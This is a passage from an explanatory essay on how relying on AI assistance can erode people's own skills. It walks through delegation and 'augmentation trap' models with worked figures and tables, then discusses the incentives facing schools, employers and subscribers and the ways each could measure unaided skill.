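The break-even calculation assumes that the team decides how much help people get. If people decide for themselves, good results may lead them to rely on the AI more, and they then practise less. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this loop with two equations:

d*θ*/d*t* = *θ*(1 − *θ*)[(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) − Δ*pθ*]

d*p*/d*t* = *κp*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *θ*ₐ)²].

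The learner's unassisted skill is *θ*, from 0 to 1, and *p* is the share of tasks they delegate to the AI. In the first equation, practice on the remaining tasks raises skill, while delegation lowers it at a rate set by Δ. In the second equation, the learner delegates more when the AI's error, (1 − *θ*ₐ)², is smaller than their own, (1 − *θ*)², where *θ*ₐ is the AI's skill and *κ* sets how quickly delegation changes. The factors *θ*(1 − *θ*) and *p*(1 − *p*) keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

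In one of Huang and Vishnoi's illustrations, a learner starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5 (Δ is 2 and *κ* is 3). Skill at first rises at a rate of 0.24 × (0.42 − 0.24) = 0.043, compared with 0.144 without AI, but reliance also rises, at 0.63 × (0.36 − 0.25) = 0.069. Skill climbs to about 0.43, then falls towards zero as the learner delegates more. If the same learner starts by delegating only 10%, their skill overtakes the AI's, so they delegate less and keep improving.

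| Share delegated at the start | Average error at the start | Skill in the long run | Average error in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.327 | 0 | 0.25 |

The learner who delegates most has the lowest error at the start and the highest in the end. Huang and Vishnoi prove more generally that if a learner starts out less skilled than the AI and delegates some tasks, their average error eventually exceeds what it would have been without AI, and stays higher. This happens because a learner who practises without AI eventually overtakes it. From then on, the learner with AI does some tasks with their own weaker skill and leaves the rest to an AI that is also worse than the unaided learner.

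The disadvantage lasts only for learners who end up delegating everything. For the learner who starts at 10%, it shrinks to nothing because both paths lead to full skill. Learners who end up delegating everything still finish with an error of 0.25, lower than the 0.327 they started with, but they miss the further improvement they would have made by practising and lose the ability to work alone.

The theorem assumes that the AI's skill is fixed and imperfect, and that practice alone eventually brings anyone close to perfection. For many tasks, neither assumption still holds. In the model, a learner who starts at 0.4 and never uses AI takes about 30 times as long to overtake an AI with a skill of 0.95 as it takes to overtake one with a skill of 0.5, and about 140 times as long if the AI's skill is 0.99. Under the theorem, the loss still comes eventually, but it could come after the person has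 retired, and it may never come if the AI improves faster than the learner.

A more capable AI also gives people more reason to delegate, so they lose their skill from a wider range of starting points. In the model, improving AI therefore makes skill loss a greater concern and the quality of the finished work a lesser one.

The model also assumes that people learn nothing from work they delegate and that they choose how much to delegate purely by comparing current results. Lira and colleagues' letter writers learned from AI's examples, which contradicts the first assumption. When Huang and Vishnoi add learning from AI output, the low-skill outcome remains, but its skill level rises above zero. It reaches half the AI's skill if this learning is as strong as the decay.

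Changing the second assumption suggests a remedy. Suppose a small inconvenience, such as having to make an attempt first, deters delegation as much as an extra 0.11 of error would. The AI's error of 0.25 then counts as 0.36, which makes the AI seem only as good as the learner who starts at 0.4. In the model, this is enough to put the learner who delegates 30% on the path to full skill. The 0.11 can't be converted directly into minutes, because Huang and Vishnoi didn't fit the model to real people, but the result shows why a small inconvenience early on could matter more than a large one later.

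Other models also predict that people will divide into groups. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), workers who don't use AI become more skilled than those who do, and the gap is widest when people rarely change how they work and skills fade quickly. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) finds that a similar split can appear when AI sometimes fails. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) adds a limit on adoption, because AI-assisted work becomes less distinctive and less valuable as more people use the same tools. All these models assume that AI use can reduce skill, so their agreement isn't evidence that it does.

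### Who bears the cost when someone else buys

A school buys software to help its pupils learn, so its interests are close to theirs. But if pupils learn less, the harm may appear years later, after they have left, while the school can see minutes of use and satisfaction scores every week. Coaching also slows pupils' work, so a class covers less material in a lesson.

A school could ask the vendor how pupils who were offered the product scored on supervised tests without AI, compared with similar pupils who used the school's existing materials. The results should include everyone who was offered the product, not just the keen minority who used it as recommended.

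An employer gets the faster work immediately and bears only part of the cost of lost skill. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model what happens when the person who decides how much AI to use thinks less far ahead than the worker. In their model, a worker's skill settles at their full potential multiplied by the share of work they still do themselves. In one version, AI helps everyone equally whatever their skill, and the best share of work to give it is

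*u* = [α − *κ* / (δ + *κ*)] / 2γ.

Here α is the AI's basic benefit, κ is how fast skill changes, γ is how quickly the benefit shrinks with use, and δ is how heavily the decision-maker discounts the future. Full potential is set at 1, so a worker without AI produces 1. Suppose α is 1.2, κ is 0.3 and γ is 1.

| Who decides | δ | AI's share of the work | Output at first | Skill in the long run | Output in the long run |
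|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient worker | 0.1 | 22.5% | 1.22 | 0.775 | 0.99 |
| An impatient manager | 0.3 | 35% | 1.30 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

The worker and the manager both knowingly accept lower output later in return for more now, but the manager makes that choice for someone else and may have moved on before output falls. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap when it leaves the worker worse off than if the firm had never adopted AI. Their model, like the delegation model, doesn't account for AI that keeps improving, which could cancel out the later fall in output.

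Firms also have an older reason to underinvest in skills. Singh and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker's 1962 argument that employers won't pay for training that workers can take to another job. A firm does need people who can step in when its AI fails, but as the AI becomes more reliable, that need shrinks and the skill becomes harder to maintain. With the learning and forgetting rates in one of Singh and colleagues' examples, a worker has to stay involved in 57% of the work to keep their skill steady if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 86% if it fails 10% of the time.

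Competition for staff can give firms a reason to favor growth over speed, because people may choose jobs that teach them something. In Singh and colleagues' model, this incentive is strongest for workers who are already fairly skilled, so beginners may miss out. Some employers protect beginners with rules. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI.

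*The Capability Transfer* (2026) points out that ordinary management accounts don't record lost skill, and argues for testing staff periodically without AI. An employer could ask its vendor to support such tests and to report the results separately for new and experienced staff. It could also ask how often staff catch errors the vendor has planted in the AI's work, which measures the skill the firm depends on most. The vendor should give the employer only group results, because employees take a risk by admitting they need practice if a manager can see individual scores.

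A subscriber pays for the product, spends the extra time and keeps any skill they gain, so their incentives are the best aligned of the three. But they can't easily see whether they are learning, and the company earns more if they keep needing help. A subscriber could ask for a short unaided test every month, with private results, and a record of the kinds of task they hand over most often.

Vendors could more easily report a score for the assistant itself. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, includes a scale for encouraging learning. It deducts 7 points for giving a complete solution and 4 for failing to ask guiding questions. The score could help a subscriber choose between tutors, but it rates the assistant's replies without testing the learner. The assistant would also lose points for giving the corrected loop to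 a programmer who needs it by noon and doesn't want to learn.
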